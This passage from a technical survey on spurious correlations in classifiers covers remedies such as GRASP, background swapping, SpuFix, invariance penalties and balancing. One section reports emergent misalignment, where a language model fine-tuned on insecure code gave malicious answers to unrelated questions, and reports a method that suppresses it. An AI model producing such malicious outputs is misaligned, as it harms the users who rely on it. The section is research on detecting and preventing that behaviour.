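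Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, because its gender labels are an outside annotator's yes-or-no judgement of people's faces. They think nobody should use the dataset as a benchmark.

### A method for fine-tuning language models

Many developers now fine-tune an existing language model on a small dataset chosen for one task instead of training a model from scratch. The choice of dataset can introduce a spurious correlation, just as the curator's choice did. In one well-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the dataset gave the same code an educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, take this as a sign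 that the original dataset had tied the task to a malicious persona.

GRASP, a method that appeared in May 2026, needs no group labels. It works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a simple correction $\Delta W$ to each of the model's weight matrices. The correction is roughly the sum of the weight updates from the training examples. If every example has the same persona, those updates all point the same way and add up, whereas examples of a varied task, from database attacks to weak passwords, produce updates in many directions.

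GRASP has three stages. The developer fine-tunes the model normally, then finds the direction in which each $\Delta W$ is strongest, given by two vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$. Finally, the developer discards the first result and fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting from each update $g$ its component in that direction:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle \, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The model keeps whatever it already knew about the persona but cannot easily learn to rely on it more.

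Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how well the recovered direction matches the persona's true direction. If $m$ measures the match, the bound has the form

$$m \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon$$

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. On the right, $\rho$ is the strength of the task's average push divided by that of the persona's, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the task spreads over 25 directions and its push is a tenth as strong as the persona's, the match is at least 0.96, ignoring noise. If its push is three times as strong, the bound is −0.2, which guarantees nothing because the left side can never be negative.

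The guarantee therefore depends on the persona's push being much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pretrained model gives the pairing of task and persona a low probability, because improbable data produce large updates. When the pairing is natural, the model already gives it a high probability, so the push is weak and, by their own account, the bound becomes vacuous. They consider this an advantage, because the method should leave natural correlations alone. But the algorithm still finds a strongest direction, and if that direction belongs to the task, the second round of training will suppress part of the task. They suggest that developers inspect the direction and decide whether to remove it.

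The pretrained model's predictions substitute for the reference population. This is convenient when no sample of the population exists, but it does not help with correlations the model learned in pretraining, such as those McMilin found between dates and pronouns.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three tasks that they chose because the assumptions plausibly hold:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Normal fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, normal | Task score, GRASP |
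|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice from Reddit, mostly right-leaning | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics (33.6% before fine-tuning) | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

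The first result is the most convincing. An otherwise identical method that used labelled examples of misalignment left 3.3% of answers misaligned after two passes through the data, and GRASP left none. The medical result rests on small numbers, since 2.7% of 800 answers is about 22. In the financial test, GRASP removed a little more than half of the political drift. The model gave better advice than after normal fine-tuning but still scored well below the 1.69 it had before any fine-tuning, so this dataset was poor training data for either method.

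### Checking the repair on a fresh sample

To test whether a repair has worked, the developer needs a new random sample of the reference population, labelled by class and context. This sample must be separate from any used to estimate the weights, tune the settings or fit the last layer. A test set split off from the original collection is not an adequate substitute.

Suppose an unrepaired bird classifier is right on 98% of birds on their usual background and 60% of the others. A repaired one is right on 93% and 90%, respectively. In the dataset, 95% of birds are on their usual background, compared with 75% in the field.

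| | Unrepaired | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the dataset's proportions | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy in the field's proportions | 88.5% | 92.3% |

The old test set would lead the developer to reject the repair. The field sample shows that it gained almost 4 points.

A random sample of 400 birds, half of each class, would include about 50 waterbirds on land. If the classifier is right on 90% of them, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to confirm a rise from 60% but too large to choose between two good remedies. The developer can narrow the margin by sampling extra birds from the rare groups, then calculate overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the field population.

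If the rare groups improve but overall accuracy in the field falls, the developer may have balanced the groups when it was enough to restore their real proportions. If accuracy on the rare groups has barely changed, the network may have memorised the few examples it had, and the next step is to regularise more strongly or collect more examples from those groups.

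## Remedies when the class definition is the cause

After a developer restores the proportions found in the field in the bird example, a classifier can still reach 75% accuracy from the background alone. Neither the pictures nor the labels show that the developer wants the classifier to use the bird. The developer therefore has to add information about what the class is meant to be, for example by rewriting the label, outlining the object or making pictures that break the usual pairing of object and background.

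### Rewriting the class or splitting the label

The easiest remedy is to write a definition of the class that specifies, for example, whether a patio has to adjoin a house. If a label covers more than its name suggests, the developer can split it. A picture of somebody skiing could have separate labels for the skis, the person and the snow.

If the context has its own label, the classifier can also correctly label pictures that show only the context. This probably helped the models trained on ImageNet-21k. But Neuhaus and colleagues found that spurious features still strongly affected some classes in those models, including "flagpole", even though ImageNet-21k has a separate class for flags.

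Giving separate labels to things that occur together does not weaken the correlation, because they still appear in the same images. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan et al., 2020) used COCO-Stuff, a version of the COCO dataset that also labels the surroundings. It has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. Ordinary classifiers trained on COCO-Stuff did much worse on objects like skis when their usual companion was absent, even though the companion had its own label.

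If a model follows instructions, the developer can put the class definition in the prompt. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) asked the multimodal model Qwen3-VL to classify the pictures in the waterbird benchmark and ignore the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, and its performance dropped significantly without the instruction. Hosseini and colleagues found that similar instructions made older models report more objects that weren't in the image, so a developer should test the prompt before relying on it.

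### Showing the model where the object is

The developer could use an outline of each object to cut it out of its context and train only on the cutouts, but would then also have to cut out the object in every picture the model is later used on. Roder and Schweighofer point out that this requires a reliable way of finding the object and adds computation to each prediction.

A method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) uses outlines only during training. It makes two altered versions of each picture. The first keeps the object but fills in the background, and the second replaces the object with filled-in background. Training raises the probability of the class for the first version and lowers it for the second. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on the waterbird benchmark, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. Its main drawback is that it needs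 an outline for every training picture.

Singh and colleagues tried to avoid using outlines by relying on class activation maps, which are heat maps of the regions that contribute to each class. When skis and a person appear together, their method penalises overlap between the two heat maps. A second penalty keeps each map close to the one from an ordinarily trained network, because the maps could otherwise avoid overlapping by moving away from both objects. For the 20 classes most dependent on a companion, mean average precision without the companion rose from 24.5% to 26.4%. With the companion, it fell from 66.2% to 64.9%, perhaps because the area around the companion also contains useful information. The method is also poorly suited to objects that cover each other, such as a person and a shirt.

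### Making counterexamples by swapping backgrounds

A photographer can wait for a duck to walk onto a lawn, but this is slow if the dataset needs thousands of such pictures. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, makes them from the existing dataset. It works as follows:

1. A person divides a small number of pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the patches that contain the bird. For the waterbird benchmark, one annotator marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
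2. A small network learns from these pictures to separate bird patches from background patches, then processes the whole training set.
3. The program cuts out each bird with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. It uses a different threshold to remove the bird from the background, so that no part of the bird stays behind for the next step to rebuild.
4. An image generator called AOT-GAN fills the hole in each background.
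5. To make a training example, the program draws a bird at random, picks a class at random, and draws a background from the pictures of that class. It resizes, rotates and shifts the bird, pastes it onto the background, and keeps the bird's label. The classifier trains on these pictures in the ordinary way.

Because the choice of background does not depend on the bird, the background no longer predicts the label. The method does not need background labels, because the class substitutes for them. About 95% of the waterbirds' backgrounds and 5% of the landbirds' backgrounds show water, so half of each kind of bird ends up on water.

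The researchers trained ResNet-50s on the full benchmark and on a version without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Worst group, full training set | Average, full training set | Worst group, no counterexamples | Average, no counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
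| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Removing the counterexamples hardly affected AutoBackSwap, while Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. This is expected under the overlap condition, since neither method can learn from a group with no examples. With a vision transformer as the classifier and no counterexamples, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8% on the worst group, compared with 45.5% for the next best method.

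The benchmark suits this method unusually well, because its makers also pasted birds onto backgrounds. The researchers tuned all the methods using worst-group accuracy on validation pictures that included the rare groups, which a developer without any counterexamples could not do. Because the test set splits each class equally between the two backgrounds, its averages do not show how much accuracy the method loses where birds keep to their habitats.

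The results were less uniform on two datasets of computer-generated pictures. One of them, Spawrious, shows four breeds of dog in six environments. On its easiest version, AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, no better than ordinary training (89.1%). In one of the harder versions, pairs of breeds swap environments between training and testing. AutoBackSwap reached 64.3% on that version, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training and 79.9% for CLIP without any training on the dataset. On the other dataset, a similar set of vehicles, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, and to 90.1% with exact outlines.

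Marking too much of the picture as bird did little harm, but marking only the patches that a bird fills completely reduced accuracy sharply, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the background. The quality of the filling mattered less, as using the picture's average colour instead of AOT-GAN reduced worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. General-purpose augmentation, such as blending pictures, was no substitute and lowered worst-group accuracy without counterexamples from 33.4% to 15.9%.

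Background swapping makes sense when the object keeps its label and stays recognizable in the new setting, as a duck does on a beach. A patio pasted into a public square is no longer a patio, so the new image would have the wrong label. A space bar on a beach keeps its label but may look like any other strip of plastic. Swapping backgrounds also doesn't remove spurious features on the object itself, such as a ring on a bird's leg.

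### Separating object and context in the features

Singh and colleagues' second method keeps the context for pictures in which it is present. It starts by finding the pairs of classes that most need treatment. For a class $b$ and a possible companion $z$, they compute

$$\text{bias}(b, z) = \frac{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in pictures with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

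using pictures held out from training. If the average probability of skis is 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without, the bias is 4. They consider only companions that occur with the class often enough, and treat the 20 pairs with the highest values.

The method then splits the network's final features at random into two halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$, each with its own weights:

$$\hat{y} = W_o^\top x_o + W_s^\top x_s$$

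For most pictures, training uses both halves as usual. When skis appear without a person, the program replaces $x_s$ with its recent average and leaves $W_s$ unchanged, so the network can learn from that picture only through $x_o$. Such pictures are rare, so they also get a higher weight, based on the square root of the ratio of ski pictures with a person to those without, $\sqrt{2209/29}$, or about 8.7. At test time the network uses both halves.

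Here is the mean average precision for the 20 classes:

| Training | Companion present | Companion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.2% | 24.5% |
| Without the pictures that show both | 28.7% | 28.4% |
| Ten times the weight on objects without their companion | 60.8% | 30.4% |
| Split features | 66.0% | 28.8% |

Simple weighting did slightly better on objects without their companions, but scored 5 points lower on the others. Splitting the features gained 4 points with almost no loss on the others, so it suits a developer who expects the usual context most of the time. Gains were largest for classes with very strong companions, at 24 points for skis and 20 for skateboards. Part of the remaining gap between the columns may exist because objects without their companions are rare, and average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer objects to find.

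The researchers also tested the network on UnRel, a collection of pictures of objects in odd situations, such as a cat on a skateboard. Mean average precision rose from 42.0% to 52.1%, although only three classes were suitable for the comparison. The method still needs some counterexamples, because with no pictures of skis alone, the special half of the features would receive no special training.

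### Editing a trained model

SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, changes a classifier's scores without retraining it. It uses their decomposition of the score for class $k$ into contributions $\alpha_l(x)$ from different directions in the network's features. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of directions that people have judged spurious, the new score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

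In the earlier example, one direction raised a picture's "hummingbird" score by 3.08 and the other lowered it by 0.08. If the first direction represents the feeder, SpuFix subtracts 3.08, which leaves the score just below the class average. It subtracts only positive contributions, because negative ones have a different meaning and do not raise the class score.

The directions come from one adversarially robust network, but the fix can be transferred to others. For each spurious direction, the researchers find the direction in the new network's features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the class's training images, then remove its positive contributions in the same way.

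| Model | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The AUCs in the table are scores on Spurious ImageNet, where a perfect score is 1. SpuFix closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score for the original network, but only 3% to 21% of the gap for the other models. The original network's figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers selected the test pictures using the same $\alpha_l$ that SpuFix subtracts.

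Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model, and its small effect on accuracy supports this. They even consider the small drop in the robust network's accuracy a good sign, since several of the new errors are on test pictures in which cropping has removed the balance beam or the puck. But SpuFix only lowers scores, so it does not help a network recognise a hummingbird away from a feeder.

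### Penalising dependence on the context

Training can also penalize a model for letting the context affect its answer. Veitch and colleagues would ideally require the output to stay the same when only the irrelevant attribute $Z$ changes, but an ordinary dataset does not show how the same bird would look on another background. They therefore derive conditions that any such predictor's outputs must meet and that a developer can check from existing data.

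The right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. If a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, the label causes the input. If the label is the number of readers who found a review helpful, the input causes the label, because readers vote after reading the text. The right condition can also depend on whether the label and the attribute are associated because of a common cause (confounding) or because of selection.

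| Direction | Reason for the association | Condition on the output $f(X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Input causes label | Selection only, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", so $f(X) \perp Z$ requires the outputs to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. With "$\mid Y$" added, this must hold within each class. "Purely spurious" means that the attribute and the part of the input it does not affect together contain everything the input reveals about the label.

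A bird's species determines how it looks, so the label causes the input. A classifier should therefore treat waterbirds on land like waterbirds on water, and likewise for landbirds. This condition is the same whether the correlation comes from the birds' habits or from how the images were collected. But when the input causes the label, the developer has to know where the correlation comes from to choose the penalty. The direction of causation is not always obvious. If an annotator calls a speck a boat because of the sea around it, the picture has partly caused the label.

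The wrong condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, can rule out even a perfect classifier. Suppose the classes are equally common, with 80% of waterbirds on water and 80% of landbirds on land. A perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for every waterbird and no landbird, so its answers are independent of the background within each class. But it answers "waterbird" for 80% of the water pictures and 20% of the land pictures, and the wrong condition requires these rates to be equal. A classifier that meets this requirement can be at most 70% accurate, and to reach 70% it must use the background to treat the same bird differently on water and on land. A classifier that used only the bird could meet the requirement only by guessing.

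The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose book reviewers are cheerful and book buyers vote generously. Gloomy reviews then come mostly from other products, where votes are harder to get, so the gloomy reviews that readers found helpful will tend to be better written than the cheerful ones. A predictor that uses only writing quality would therefore violate the condition within each class, even though it ignores mood.

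Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. For an attribute with two values, the penalty for $f(X) \perp Z$ is

$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

and the other penalty adds up the same distance within each class. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

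They tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one test, where the review score caused the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that their form correlated with the score. Changing the form at test time changed the prediction in 1.4% of cases with the right penalty and at best 2.8% with the wrong one. Strong versions of the wrong penalty also made the model much less accurate. In another test, where the model predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. The bird calculation shows how the wrong penalty can do this.

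The right penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. Ordinary models became much less accurate as it moved away from its training value, and one did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty lost less accuracy, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. Results were similar for negation words in the inference dataset MNLI. Its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the input, and only the penalty within each class improved worst-group accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input.

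This approach needs a record of the attribute, or a good proxy for it, and meeting the condition does not guarantee that a model ignores the attribute. The approach can also discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm cannot use that extra detail, even if it would help everywhere.

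### What it costs to ignore the context

When part of the evidence is blurred, a model that ignores context loses accuracy wherever context correlates with the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this loss can occur even if the core features fully determine the label, because a small dataset may not show how every core feature affects the label.

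In their example, the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training finds the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, this model in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. Compared with the weight of 0 without $s$, this is much closer to the true weight of 2 if $\alpha$ is 1.5, but further away if $\alpha$ is −2.

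They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA pictures to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received the spurious attribute, whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of pictures | With the earrings attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
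| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the attribute lowered the average result by 1 point but changed the results for individual groups by up to 26 points. A developer who looked only at the average would miss both the benefit and the harm. In another experiment, with pairs of digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, so the loss from missing examples should matter less in large datasets.

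Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. A network with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs correctly classified 37.0% of the people with earrings only. Without the hair colour input, accuracy on this group fell to 33.3%.

Khani and Liang recovered much of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. A model that used the spurious feature labelled 50,000 new pictures, and a model without the feature then learned from both the real labels and these predictions. Average accuracy on the lipstick task rose from 82.5% to 83.2%, while accuracy for people wearing earrings but no lipstick fell from 59.1% to 58.7%. The technique helped less with toxic comments, partly because the labels themselves were biased. For example, annotators had marked as toxic a statement that a user was gay.

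### Keeping the context and declaring it

The loss of accuracy from removing a real correlation can be a reason to keep it. In the earlier example with blurred birds, using the bird and background together was 5 points more accurate than using the bird alone where the correlation held, and 15 points less accurate where background and class were unrelated. If all mistakes matter equally, using both is better as long as less than a quarter of the pictures come from places where background and class are unrelated. A developer who keeps the context should state which correlation the model relies on and where it holds, and measure it again before using the model at a new site.

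A model can also adjust its use of context to each site. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) takes up this idea and proposes using invariant predictions to harness spurious features.

For example, suppose a classifier that uses only the bird is right 90% of the time on any background. At a new site, it labels 66% of the pictures with water "waterbird". If $p$ is the true share of waterbirds in those pictures, then $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.66$, so $p$ is 70%. The developer has measured how informative water is at this site without labelling any pictures, and can use water as evidence when the bird is blurred. The calculation fails if the classifier's mistakes depend on the background.

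### Whether balancing can remove every such correlation

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a language dataset removes either too little or too much. Suppose a dataset has four reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the pairs without learning what "not" means, and it may then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would require negative reviews that say "very good", and the words in these two-word reviews would then no longer predict the label. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of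 the useful ones.

They also doubt that such a level would be desirable, because models would lose fallback meanings they need. They make an exception for social biases, where preventing harm can justify removing a correlation, and accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) proposes three alternatives to further balancing. The first is to add texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes a word's meaning. The second is to let models abstain or ask a question. For example, a reviewer writes that a film was, to their great surprise, different from what they had expected. This could be praise or complaint, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. The third is to use models that need few or no examples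 of the task, instead of fine-tuning on large datasets.

Later results with images give reason to doubt that last proposal. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on the waterbird benchmark without any training on it, far below what ordinary training on the full dataset achieved. Schwartz and Stanovsky had themselves warned that models can pick up spurious correlations in pretraining.

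Their main argument is strong against balancing every feature, but much weaker against balancing one feature that the developer has named. If water is made equally common behind both kinds of bird, the birds' shapes, bills and feet remain as informative as before.

### Balancing the groups on purpose

Group DRO and balancing can still be useful when the correlation is real, but they need a different justification. A developer can justify correcting a distorted sample by pointing to the population, but balancing a faithful sample makes the data less representative, so the justification has to come from the task. The developer may not know where people will use the model, may consider mistakes on rare groups especially serious, or may want the label to depend only on the bird.

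A faithful sample also loses less of its effective size when balanced. Of 1,000 birds in field proportions, 750 are on their usual background and get a weight of 2/3, while the other 250 get a weight of 2. The effective sample size is 750, compared with 190 for the distorted collection of the same size. In the bird example, balancing also removes the conflict between Veitch and colleagues' two conditions, because a perfect classifier would then predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds.

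Balancing does not guarantee that a model ignores the background. Khani and Liang prove that, in linear regression with more features than examples, a model can still use a feature that is independent of the label in the training data, because other features can link the two. The developer should record that the change in proportions was deliberate, so that someone who later compares the dataset with the field does not mistake the change for a sampling error and undo it.

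### Matching the remedy to the origin

Some remedies work for either origin, but the information they need, their cost and the way to test them differ.

| Remedy | Origin it fits | Information required | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect again | Sampling | The population's proportions and access to every group | Time and money | Fresh random sample of the population |
| Weight by inverse selection probability | Sampling | Selection probabilities and examples from every group | Smaller effective sample | Fresh random sample of the population |
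| Remove recording traces | Sampling | Where every trace is | Possible loss of content | Try to predict the source from the cleaned pictures |
| Balance groups or use Group DRO | Either; a deliberate choice if the correlation is real | Group labels and examples from every group | Lower average accuracy where the correlation holds | Accuracy in each group, and overall accuracy in field proportions |
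| Rewrite or split the label | Class definition | A written definition | Relabelling | Agreement between annotators; pictures of the context alone |
| Train with outlines | Either, unless the context defines the class | An outline for every training picture | Annotation | Real pictures of the object in unusual places |
| Swap backgrounds | Either, unless the context defines the class | Rough marks on a few hundred pictures | Some annotation; unnatural pictures | Real pictures of the object in unusual places |
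| Split the features | Class definition, when context should remain useful | Labels for the companions and a few counterexamples | Little, in Singh and colleagues' tests | Results with and without the companion |
| SpuFix | Either | A list of spurious directions | Little accuracy, but often little benefit | Pictures of the feature without the object |
| Penalise dependence | Either | The attribute, the causal direction and sometimes the origin | Lower accuracy on data like the training data | Change only the attribute and compare the answers |
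| Keep the context and declare it | Class definition | Where the model will be used | Errors where the correlation fails | Measure the correlation at each new site |
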